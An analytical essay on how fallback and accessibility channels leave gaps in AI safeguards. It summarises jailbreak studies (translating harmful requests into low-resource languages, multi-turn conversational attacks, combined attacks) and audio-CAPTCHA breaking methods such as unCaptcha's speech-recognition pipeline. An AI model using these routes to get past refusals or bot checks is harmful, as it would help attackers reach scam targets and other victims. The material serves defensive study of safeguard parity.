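# Fallback and accessibility channels as the weak link in AI safeguards

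## What a channel is, and why the least protected one matters

Systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accept requests in many forms. A person can type in English, use one of hundreds of other languages, speak, photograph a page of writing, or send text straight to the model through a programming interface (an API). Each of these routes is a channel, and so is the route by which an answer comes back. Developers do most of their safety training and testing on the main channel, usually typed English in the current flagship model. Many other channels exist to include people or to keep a service running. Speech is an accessibility channel for someone who can't see a screen or can't read. An older model that takes over when the newest one is down, too costly or blocked is a fallback.

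A capable model gives the same answer to a harmless question, such as how long to boil an egg, whether the user types it in English, says it aloud, sends a photo of it in a note, or types it in Twi, a language of Ghana. But the input differs. Typed English reaches the model as a short string of characters. Speech arrives either as a transcript from a separate speech-recognition program or, in some newer systems, as sound that the model processes directly. The photographed note arrives as an image, and the model has to find the words in it. Twi also arrives as characters, but in combinations that were rare in the model's training text, because it is a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training.

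Now suppose the request is for help poisoning somebody. The four versions still mean the same thing, so the model should refuse all four. Whether it does depends on the safeguards on each channel.

### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is anything that stops harmful use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes safeguards in the model from safeguards in the system around it, and the second group provides much of the protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers one underlying model under two names. The two versions differ in what surrounds the model. Fable, which is for everyone, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access.

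Refusal training is the innermost layer. Developers show the model harmful requests and train it to decline them. The training changes the model itself, so no channel bypasses this layer entirely. But the examples are mostly in the forms that developers thought of, and a refusal learned on typed English may not carry over to a voice recording.

The next layer is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the service's operator places before the user's message. Switching channels can remove this layer completely, because a consumer app has a system prompt but a bare API call has one only if the customer writes it.

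Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check inputs or outputs and flag or block harmful ones. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each detecting one type of violation. They can add cautionary instructions to the system prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the response. A classifier can miss harmful material in a channel for two reasons. It may never receive the material. If audio goes directly to the model and the classifier takes only text, the classifier has nothing to check until the model replies. Or it may receive the material but be unable to interpret it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early analysis of why safety training fails, points out that a filter less capable than the model it guards cannot flag harmful content that it is unable to decode. Some detectors also work on only one channel.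 For example, Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, but only on its own products.

The outermost layer is account monitoring. Staff and automated tools look for patterns across many conversations, then warn the user or ban the account. The form of any one request matters less, though a monitoring tool that summarises conversations still has to interpret them. Monitoring also requires an account, so it doesn't cover someone running an older downloadable model on a home computer.

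The usual argument for stacking layers is that one catches what another lets through. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a Help Net Security article on the International AI Safety Report, reproduces the standard picture of this, a row of Swiss cheese slices whose holes don't line up. A change of channel can line them up, because both layers probably learned from similar data and so tend to be weak in the same places. To take invented numbers, suppose that in typed English, refusal training fails on 20% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10% of those, so 2% get through. If each layer fails half the time in some rare language, 25% get through, even though both layers still block some requests.

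### Measuring protection

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Developers often publish the harmless response rate instead, which is the share that don't. A model that declines everything would score perfectly on both, so testers also count over-refusals, where the model declines a harmless request.

The two developer-side measures appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report of test results released with the model in September. Anthropic tested the model on prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, once through the API with no system prompt and once with the system prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai. The harmless response rate was 94.67% without the system prompt and 99.53% with it, so harmful answers were about eleven times as common without it (about 5.3% versus 0.5%). Over-refusal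 rose from 0% to 0.34% with the system prompt. Both runs left out the classifiers and other protections that Anthropic applies in production, so the figures reflect only refusal training and the system prompt.

Classifiers can make an even bigger difference against determined attackers. In Anthropic's tests, its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help despite its training or set-up to refuse) from 86% to 4.4%. On a channel that those classifiers could not read, the success rate would presumably return to nearly 86%. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing power and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the successor system, gives the same 0.38% as a refusal rate on production traffic, which is slightly different because some of that traffic should be refused.

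Small differences in definition like this one matter a good deal when comparing channels, and so does the strictness of the grading. Fable 5.1 scored below the earlier Claude Opus 5 on the API. Anthropic traced most of the shortfall to questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. Many of those answers actively discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged them for the procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have given the same answers a higher score. A gap between two channels in one study, graded the same way, is therefore much better evidence than a gap between two studies.

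Answers that are neither refusals nor help are also a problem. Wei and colleagues gave these a separate label, "unclear", for cases where the model misunderstood the request or went off topic. A scheme with only two labels usually counts such answers as harmless, so a model that understood no Twi would have a perfect harmless response rate in Twi.

What one would like across channels is safeguard parity: equal protection, counting both the harmful answers given and the harmless requests refused.

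### The weak-link arithmetic

Suppose a service has three channels, with the following invented figures.

| Channel | Share of traffic | Attack success rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed English | 90% | 2% | 1.80 points |
| Speech | 9% | 5% | 0.45 points |
| One rare language | 1% | 25% | 0.25 points |
| All traffic | 100% | | 2.50% |

The 2.5% average weights each channel by its share of other users' traffic, so it is the success rate of an attacker who picks a channel at random in those proportions. Attackers have no reason to do that. One who can choose will use the rare language and succeed 25% of the time, ten times the average.

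A team that judged itself on the average would also choose the wrong repair. If the developer halves the typed-English rate to 1%, the average falls to 1.6%, but the attacker's best option stays at 25%. If the developer cuts the rare-language rate from 25% to 5%, the average falls only from 2.5% to 2.3%, but the attacker's best option falls by four fifths.

Repeated attempts widen the gap between the two channels. If attempts were independent, ten in typed English would succeed at least once about 18% of the time, and ten in the rare language about 94% of the time. These are rough upper figures, because a model that refuses one wording often refuses the next. Monitoring may also catch someone who keeps trying.

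*Jailbroken* shows how much an attacker gains from being able to choose among attacks. Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests that the developers' own testers had used. The best single attack worked on 94% of them against GPT-4 and 84% against Claude v1.3. An attacker who could use whichever of 28 attacks suited the request succeeded on all 32 against both models. Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks almost completely, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks still succeeded on every request. The models are long obsolete and many of the attacks were tricks of wording in typed English, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems, but an attacker still needs only one attack that works.

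Pooled results can hide a weak channel, as averages over traffic can. The Fable 5.1 test covered seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), but Anthropic's headline table gives a single rate for all of them. If each language supplied the same number of prompts, a pooled rate of 94.67% could mean 96% in six languages and under 87% in the seventh. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the pooled rate doesn't rule it out.

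The arithmetic depends on the attacker knowing where the weak spot is. A poorly protected language is easy to find, because machine translation is free and the number of languages is limited. Finding a more unusual route may take skill. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores discoverability separately. A technique that is already public gets the highest score, and one that took specialists months to find and that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

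### How good is the answer?

A 25% success rate counts every answer that gets through, though some may be worthless. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is hard to check whether bomb instructions are correct, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. All eight jailbreaks got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) had already reported in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that common scoring methods overstate success compared with human judgment, and that jailbreaks that defeat safety training tend to make the model less capable.

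This could greatly change the weak-link calculation. If the full 92% loss applied to answers in the rare language, only 8% of the successful ones would be useful, and 8% of 25% is 2%. That equals the typed-English rate, assuming every English answer is good. The weakest channel would then be no more dangerous than the main one to the attacker's intended target.

I would be wrong, though, to treat 92% as typical.

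That drop was the largest in the study, and a jailbreak that buries a request in elaborate instructions may confuse a model in a way that a plain translation does not. Answers lose little or no quality in a channel where the model works well. Attackers can also improve a poor answer by asking again or checking it elsewhere. Anthropic's severity scale gives a lower score to a technique that yields many outputs of which only some work, because the attacker still needs the expertise to tell which ones do. Answer quality therefore needs to be measured in each channel, along with the success rate.

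### Mismatched generalization

The leading explanation for why side channels would be weaker comes from Wei and colleagues, who called it mismatched generalization. A model first trains on a huge, varied body of text and picks up languages, formats and notations that nobody set out to teach it. Safety training comes later and uses a much smaller, narrower set of examples. General training therefore covers some inputs that safety training doesn't, and encoded text was their clearest example. For such inputs, they wrote, "the model responds, but without safety considerations".

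They distinguish this from a second failure, competing objectives, in which an attacker words a request so that following instructions conflicts with refusing. That attack works in typed English, so mismatched generalization is the failure more relevant to channels. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks, extends it to models that take images as well as text.

It remains a hypothesis, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude and described their own confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea by proposing that attacks a model resists individually can succeed in combination, because the combination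 is less like anything in the safety training.

The hypothesis makes predictions that can be tested against real cases. Gaps should be widest where a model understands a channel well but was trained on few safety examples from it. They should be narrower where the model understands almost nothing, because it can't give useful help with anything harmful there. Adding safety examples from the neglected channel should also narrow them. A new model that can handle a new form of input may have a gap its predecessor didn't, which is why Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem.

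A gap in protection between channels does not by itself prove that the model's safety training failed to generalize. A missing system prompt can also cause a gap, as can a classifier that never receives the audio. Identifying the cause matters because connecting a missing filter is faster and cheaper than doing more safety training.

### Who a gap harms

Most research on jailbreaks focuses on attackers. An attacker seeks out the weak channel, and the victim is someone else, such as the target of a scam, who may never have used the system. The highest success rate among the channels an attacker can reach is the relevant measure for that victim.

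Other people use the weak channel with no intention of evading safeguards, because it is the only one they can use. They may speak only Igala, a low-resource language of Nigeria, or depend on voice because they are blind. Suppose an Igala speaker in despair asks about overdoses. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should handle conversations about self-harm, so that it neither refuses to engage nor misreads the user's intent. If that care doesn't carry over to Igala, the user gets a worse and possibly dangerous reply. The failure rate that matters to this user is the one in their own channel, which they face every time they use the service. Because that channel carries only 1% of traffic, its failures barely affect the average, but on a service with 100 million users, 1% would be roughly a million people.

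A garbled reply may protect an attacker's intended victim, but it is a hazard to someone who asks about medicine in good faith. Caution also burdens ordinary users. Anthropic says it set the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 with a wide "safety margin", which deliberately blocks some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. A developer unsure how well a classifier understands a language might widen the margin for that language too, and its speakers would then have more of their harmless questions refused.

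Switching off the weak channel is the quickest repair and protects the scam target at once, but it leaves the Igala speaker without the service.

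## Audio CAPTCHAs: an early accessible alternative that machines could pass

Websites faced this choice years before chatbots did. A CAPTCHA is a short test that a visitor to a site must pass before opening an account, posting a comment or buying a ticket. It is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, which could otherwise open thousands of accounts and send spam from them. In the early version, visitors had to type the distorted letters they were shown.

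A blind visitor can't read the letters in a picture CAPTCHA. Screen readers, the programs that read a page aloud, need text, but a text description of the letters would give the answer to every other program too. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the web standards body, describes the compromise in the body's accessibility guidelines, WCAG. A site may leave the letters undescribed if it labels the puzzle as a CAPTCHA and offers a version for another sense. So sites kept the picture as the main channel and added an accessibility channel, a button that plays spoken letters or digits, usually over noise. People who are both deaf and blind could use neither channel.

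### Programs that passed the spoken test

*The Failure of Noise-Based Non-Continuous Audio Captchas* (Bursztein, Beauxis and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on the recordings used by six commercial services. The program measured loudness over time and extracted the peaks, which were usually the spoken characters. It then matched each peak to a letter or digit, using what it had learned from labelled examples. About 300 labelled recordings and 20 minutes of training were enough for the hardest services, and one desktop computer could then solve tens of tests a minute.

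The program passed 89% of the tests from Authorize.net, 82% from eBay, 49% from Microsoft, 45% from Yahoo and 41% from Digg. It passed only 1.5% of the tests from reCAPTCHA, which mixed in stray voices. The researchers counted a test as broken at 1%, because someone who controls a network of hijacked computers can make a hundred attempts for each fake account, so reCAPTCHA was broken too.

People did not do well on the same recordings. Bursztein and colleagues paid online workers to label 10,000 recordings from each of Microsoft, Yahoo and reCAPTCHA, and three workers agreed on the answer for only about 10% of them. The researchers had to leave out Google's own audio test because they couldn't get reliable answers from people to check the program against.

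By 2017 an attacker no longer had to train a model. *unCaptcha* (Bock, Patel and Hughey, 2017) broke the audio test in reCAPTCHA, which by then belonged to Google and was used on hundreds of thousands of sites. The program opened a sign-up page, pressed the audio button, downloaded the clip and split it at the silences into ten digits. It sent each digit to six free speech recognition services. These were built for ordinary speech and often returned words, so the program used a lookup table to turn "free" into 3 and "mine" into 9, and settled disagreements between services by a weighted vote. No single service could pass more than about 10% of the tests this way, but together they passed 85% of 459 tests at the hardest setting, in 5.4 seconds on average. reCAPTCHA accepted these answers even though the clips lasted 19 seconds and a person could not have finished listening in that time.

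The quality of Google's picture puzzles did not affect this attack, because a visitor could pass the CAPTCHA by solving only the audio test.

Bock and colleagues recommended a larger vocabulary than ten digits, and Google switched to spoken phrases. The change helped the attacker, because speech recognition services are built to recognize phrases. The updated attack succeeded 90% of the time, according to The Register's *Google-whisperers beat reCaptcha voice challenge with 90% success rate* (2019).

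### How blind users fared

Braille Monitor (2009), the magazine of the National Federation of the Blind, described a small usability test in which six blind people each tried five audio CAPTCHAs. They succeeded 46% of the time, and a correct answer took 65 seconds on average. If failed attempts took as long, getting through once would take about two minutes and twenty seconds on average. The same calculation gives a little over six seconds for unCaptcha, though on a different, later test.

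Thirty attempts is a small sample, but Bigham and Cavender (2009) also found that audio tests were harder and slower than visual ones for both blind and sighted people. Part of the difficulty came from the web page, because a blind user who moves from the play button to the answer box hears the screen reader talking over the recording. Bigham and Cavender built controls that work from inside the answer box, and blind participants' success rate rose by 59%. These controls don't help an attacker, because a program that downloads the audio file doesn't use them.

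Better controls could not make an unintelligible recording clear. A sighted person can keep looking at a distorted picture until it makes sense, but a sound is gone once it has played, and W3C notes that many sites play a new clip when a listener asks for a repeat. In Marketplace's *Why blind internet users are angry with Google, CAPTCHA* (2013), one man said he had listened about 30 times without passing.

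### Why more noise made things worse

Designers reasonably chose noise at first, relying on an early study that found people understood spoken digits in noise better than speech recognisers did. But a program can manage with a much lower success rate than a person can. Suppose extra noise cuts a program's success rate from 50% to 5% and a person's from 90% to 45%. The program now needs about twenty attempts per account instead of two, which takes a minute or so at tens of tests a minute, while the person fails more than half the time.

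That example may overstate the protection noise gives, since it assumes that noise hurts the program more than it hurts people. Bursztein and colleagues generated their own test recordings with about nine kinds of interference at different volumes. With repetitive noise such as echo or crackle, their program stayed above 80% in all cases but one, and they suspected that computers cope with such noise better than people do. The program had the most difficulty with music and singing. People can pick one voice out of several, so the researchers recommended this kind of interference for future designs.

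In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried 30 recordings from each of seven audio CAPTCHAs on five AI systems and 63 people, 36 of whom were visually impaired.

| Audio test | What the listener hears | People, first attempt | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geetest | Numbers, no noise | 100% | 100% |
| Google | Distorted speech in noise | 23% | 97% |
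| Telephone | Phone-quality speech in noise | 23% | 30% |
| MTCaptcha | Numbers over music | 80% | 47% |
| Arkose Labs | Sounds to identify | 77% | 47% |
| Math | A spoken sum | 80% | 63% |
| Character | A digit to count | 50% | 97% |

People's success falls from 100% on Geetest's clean recordings to 23% on Google's distorted ones, while the best machine's falls by three points. The human figures somewhat understate how well individuals did, because three people heard each recording and the study counted only the one who needed the most attempts. If the three were equally able and independent, 23% would mean that a single listener passes about 62% of the time, which is still below the worst AI result of 70% on Google's test.

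People did much better than machines on MTCaptcha, which supports the advice about music. But the machines' 47% success rate is still far above a 1% threshold, and the AI systems in the study were small or dated from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

Other designs are meant to use sounds that only people can interpret. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum hid real words among gibberish, and machines solved 14% of the tests while people solved 60%, according to *Researchers develop secure audio captchas* (2016). *Attacks as Defenses* (2022) describes recordings made from sounds that speech recognisers mishear, which gives them about a one in 25,000 chance of transcribing a recording correctly. Ding and colleagues reduced speech to a few whistling tones. Listeners hear a clear phrase, then choose the whistled clip that matches it. Every listener passed on the first attempt,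 and the AI systems never passed.

That result is less certain than it sounds, because thirty recordings are too few to tell a success rate of zero from one of a few per cent, and nobody tried a model trained on whistled speech. When Ding and colleagues switched off the step that lowers each clip's quality by a random amount, a simple program that compared loudness solved every test. All such designs also depend on a weakness in speech recognition that developers already want to remove, since customers want dictation that works in a noisy street. Jeffrey Bigham told Marketplace in 2013 that the tests people found easier were probably the easiest for programs too.

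### Do picture tests still stop AI agents?

Visual tests held out longer. On Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 set of interactive puzzles, the best AI agents succeeded only about 40% of the time, well below people, according to *CaptchaMind* (2026). (An agent here is a model that operates a web page by itself, clicking and typing.)

A year later, most of that margin was gone. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ten kinds of visual test. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% on uncluttered pages, and the five leading models read distorted letters correctly 98% to 100% of the time. Scores fell when the test also checked the agent's behavior, such as whether it dragged a slider plausibly. Gemini 3.1 Pro then had the best average, at 45%, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 88% to 24% on the same kinds of puzzle.

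The behaviour check didn't stop agents for long either. In October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 passed 67% of behaviour-checked tests in an ordinary agent set-up and 80% in one designed for the purpose. Both studies used simulated pages, whereas a live site can also check cookies and network addresses. Still, the picture puzzle itself now stops few capable agents. On this evidence, the audio test is no longer much weaker than the visual one, because the visual test has become less effective.

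### Ways out of the test

The most widely used replacement is a score that the site calculates in the background. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, uses a visitor's behavior to estimate whether they are human, without a puzzle. W3C welcomes this, since a test that requires nothing of the user can't exclude anyone.

Behaviour checks reduce privacy. W3C lists what Google collected for the previous version, the "I'm not a robot" checkbox: its own cookies from the past six months, the browser's plug-ins and language, and the visitor's clicks on the page. If someone blocks cookies or browses privately, the system has less information and may fall back to a traditional puzzle. W3C found that many people who use assistive technology also got these puzzles, apparently because they navigate by keyboard. Behaviour checks can therefore repeat the problem with noise, because some disabled people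 behave more like a program than the average visitor does.

Google also began to withhold the audio test from some visitors, instead showing them a message that their computer or network might be sending automated queries. This stops a program like unCaptcha, but it also locks out blind people whom the system wrongly flags, because they have no other test they can use.

A second replacement is device attestation, which checks the visitor's hardware. Cloudflare, an internet company, proposed a scheme in which the user touches a security key or unlocks a phone, and the device sends cryptographic proof that a known manufacturer made it. Any fingerprint data stays on the device, and the site doesn't learn who the user is. People can choose hardware that suits their disability, which W3C counts as a clear advantage. But they must own an approved device, and the proof shows only that such a device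 is present, so an attacker could buy some and automate them.

Passkeys use the same web standard to replace passwords. The device keeps a secret key, which the user unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, so there is no password to remember or transcribe. This makes logging in much easier, but a passkey proves only that the visitor is the one who registered earlier. It doesn't prove that the visitor is human, as a CAPTCHA is meant to, because a program can also register.

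Accessibility rules have moved in the same direction. WCAG 2.2, which W3C published in October 2023, added a criterion called Accessible Authentication. At the middle of WCAG's three levels, no login step may depend on a mental test, such as recalling a password or typing out characters, unless the site offers another method or lets the user get help from a tool such as a password manager. An audio test that asks for typed digits therefore fails unless the site provides one of these options. Tests that ask users to pick out objects in pictures are still allowed at this level, though not at the strictest one. Blind people can't use picture tests, so they still rely on the older rule about offering a version for another sense. The criterion also covers only logins, while many CAPTCHAs protect sign-up forms and comment boxes.

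Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* (2026) announce a preview in July of an "AI-resistant" test in which the visitor scans a QR code with a phone. On Android, the test requires Google Play services. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* points out that this could shut out people who run Google-free versions of Android. The test also requires blind users to aim a camera at the code on the screen.

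People who can't complete Google's phone check can choose a visual or audio challenge instead, and so can an AI agent. The phone check is therefore only as strong as the older audio challenge, unless Google withholds both alternatives from suspicious visitors, which would risk locking out blind users again.

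## Low-resource languages: how large the gap is

An audio CAPTCHA is a separate test, so a website can withhold it from suspicious visitors. Languages are harder to withhold because developers don't add them to a model one by one. A model trained on enough Zulu text will answer in Zulu wherever it answers in English, whether or not anyone has tested its refusals in Zulu.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported the best-known result on this channel in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated the answers back. The translation cost about two cents per thousand characters. People labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or unclear. In at least one of four low-resource languages, 79% of the requests succeeded, compared with fewer than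 1% in English.

| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The 79% figure is for an attacker who tries every request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani and succeeds if any of the four works. An attacker who used only one of these languages would have succeeded 35% of the time on average. Trying four languages with a moderate amount of training text, including Bengali, worked for 22% of requests, and trying four with plenty, including Italian and Arabic, worked for 11%.

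GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, even though Hmong looks safer than Zulu in the first column. If we leave out the unclear answers, 86% of the Hmong answers were harmful, compared with 76% of the Zulu answers. GPT-4 was bad at Hmong and often just named the language or translated the request into English. Yong and colleagues did not work out how many of the unclear answers came from bad translations and how many from GPT-4's weak grasp of the language.

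### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026), the broadest recent test, compared ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It measured the conditional bypass rate, which is the share of requests a model answered safely in English but unsafely after translation. The mean rate ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model.

The bypasses were concentrated in some language families, largely the same ones for every model. Migone cautions that this shared pattern is confounded with translation that degenerates into garbled text. A family may rank high because the models' safeguards are weak in it or because translation software handles it badly. Models also differed in which families they were weak in, and those differences survived every control Migone applied. Bad translation can't easily explain these differences, because all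 ten models received the same translations.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) gives more detail on what appears to be the same study. It describes ten models, 79 languages and about 210,000 answers, or roughly 266 requests per model in each language. Commercial software translated the requests, which came from public test sets, and people checked samples. An automated grader then marked each answer safe or unsafe. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages (a family that includes Zulu and Yoruba) and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. The rate of unsafe answers rises by less than the odds do. If the Indo-European rate were 30%, for example, these odds would imply a rate of 41% to 45% in the other two groups.

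Welo Data has a commercial interest in the result. It calls itself a leader in multilingual AI training data (Welo Data, 2025) and announced that Migone would present the research at a technology conference in Qatar (Welo Data, 2026). An independent replication would be valuable. Still, Migone's paper discloses the translation problem. It also reports that nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated the conditional rate in three different ways from the same answers, which makes the results harder to use for marketing.

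### How the measure changes the answer

Welo Data also reports the difference in the unsafe rate between English and the other languages in percentage points, which ranges from under 6 for some models to 25 for others. This sounds milder than 21.9% to 44.4%, but both sets of figures can describe the same answers.

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests, first in English and then in language X.

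| | Unsafe in X | Safe in X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Safe in English | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raw unsafe rate in X is 30%, and the gap between the languages is 20 points. The conditional bypass rate is 25 out of 90, or 27.8%. It is higher than the gap mainly because it excludes the five requests that became safe in X.

Suppose a second model gives 40 unsafe answers in each language, 25 of them to the same requests. Its raw rate is 40%, and its gap is zero. But 15 of the 60 requests it answered safely in English got unsafe answers in X, so its conditional rate is 25%, almost as high as the first model's. The second model is therefore worse than the first by raw rate but much better by gap.

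A speaker of X faces the raw rate. The gap measures how far the developer is from equal protection. The conditional rate matters to an attacker who has been refused in English and is deciding whether to try translation.

Randomness in a model's answers also affects conditional rates, because a few requests would switch from safe to unsafe even if the tester repeated them in English. If 20 of the 100 requests get a harmful answer half the time in any language, and the other 80 never do, about ten will be unsafe in English on the first try. Of the 90 safe ones, ten still have a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer in X, so about five will. The conditional rate is then about 5.6% (5 of 90) with no language effect at all. Testers could measure this baseline by sending every English request a second time.

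Garbled answers can affect the results more. Suppose ten of the 25 new unsafe answers in the table were nonsense that a grader had flagged for containing alarming words. Recounting them as harmless would shrink the gap from 20 points to 10 and the conditional rate from 27.8% to 16.7%. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, has a third label, "deflected", which serves the same purpose as Wei and colleagues' "unclear". *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and found that when models appeared safe in languages they understood poorly, it was mostly because they failed to engage with the request.

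### Models that do worse in English

The strongest evidence against a universal gap comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). They used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests, each in English and nine other languages, from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng and colleagues, 2023). They tested 16 models from five developers, most of them at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million answers.

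Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave harmful answers most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok's harmful rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Poor comprehension doesn't explain this gap, because only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed a failure to understand, and English stayed six to nine percentage points worse than the low-resource languages. GPT models were instead often worst in Swahili or Javanese, though their overall harmful rates were only 4.2% to 6.6%.

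Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so 22 out of 61 is better read as six models out of 16. When Zhang and colleagues used a second test set, XSafety, English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, out of 53, but eight Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern and eight GPT configurations now did. The reversal seems real, but which models show it depends partly on the requests.

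To find out where failures come from, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory from exam design. An examiner who sees a low mark needs to know whether the student was weak or the questions were hard. Here the model is the student, each harmful request is a question, and a safe answer counts as correct. The statistical model estimates the chance of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

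where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The Greek letters stand for separate influences:

- θ is the AI model's general tendency to answer safely, and δ adjusts it for one language.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty that a language adds to every request.
- τ is whatever extra difficulty remains for one request in one language.
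- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

With invented values of α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0, the chance of a safe answer in English is 88%. If Swahili adds γ = 0.5 and this request adds τ = 0.5, the chance falls to 73%. For a model that is unusually careful in Swahili, with δ = 1, it returns to 88%. A plain success rate combines these effects, although they need different fixes. A low δ suggests a problem with the model's training in that language. A high τ affects every model, and the first thing to check is the translation of the request.

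The statistical model's parameters can't all vary freely, because a hard language would then look identical to one in which every request happens to be hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that behaved similarly in all ten languages and held their τ close to zero. In simulations based on their data, up to 27% of the requests chosen this way were unsuitable. The share was 60% in a deliberately extreme simulation, where half the requests were harder in the other languages and none were easier. The method still predicts well. When the researchers left out one language and then took a safe and an unsafe answer from it, the model gave the safe one the higher chance of being safe 87.5% of the time.

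These estimates show a low-resource effect, but mostly for particular requests. In Javanese, 44% of requests were harder to handle safely than in English after allowing for the language's overall difficulty. The figure was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest values of τ were more common for requests about theft and weapons than for those about abstract topics such as discrimination.

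### Translation quality

Bad translation could make the measured gap look larger or smaller. If it garbles a harmful request, the model can't help with the harm, and the language looks safe. If it makes a harmful request harmless, a model that answers may look unsafe. MultiJail has examples of the second kind, such as a translation that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers who checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions found problems in 106 of 945 translations. Although severe mistranslations badly distorted a few requests, Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

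Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that translation quality is the critical factor. They tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. On 47 single requests, translation alone achieved little, and only DeepSeek had a success rate above 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance.

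Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with the 83% rate that Deng and colleagues reported for Swahili in 2023, and conclude that safeguards have improved. The two figures aren't comparable. Deng and colleagues tested translated requests both alone and with an added jailbreak text. With the requests alone, an attacker who could choose among all the languages succeeded against ChatGPT 44.76% of the time, so no single language can have reached 83%, and that figure must come from the test with the jailbreak text. Protection against plain translation has probably improved since 2023, but by less than this comparison suggests.

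Conversations were far more effective than single requests. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 conversations in which people gradually led a model towards a harmful answer. Depending on the model, these succeeded 52.7% to 83.6% of the time in English, 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili. The rates were lower in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where more answers were irrelevant or gibberish. The conversations came from a collection of attacks that had already succeeded in English, which probably raises the English rates relative to the others.

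Native speakers then corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves against three of the models.

| Language | Replayed conversation | Native speaker | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 points |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 points |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 point |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 points |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 points |

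Much of the improvement probably came from people adapting to the model's replies, although Marx and Dunaiski credit better translation. The English speakers had no translation to correct, yet their success rate rose by 15 points, more than in isiZulu or isiXhosa. Individual skill also mattered, with success rates among the isiZulu speakers ranging from 29% to 79%. The study also reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and success, apparently calculated from the averages of only four languages.

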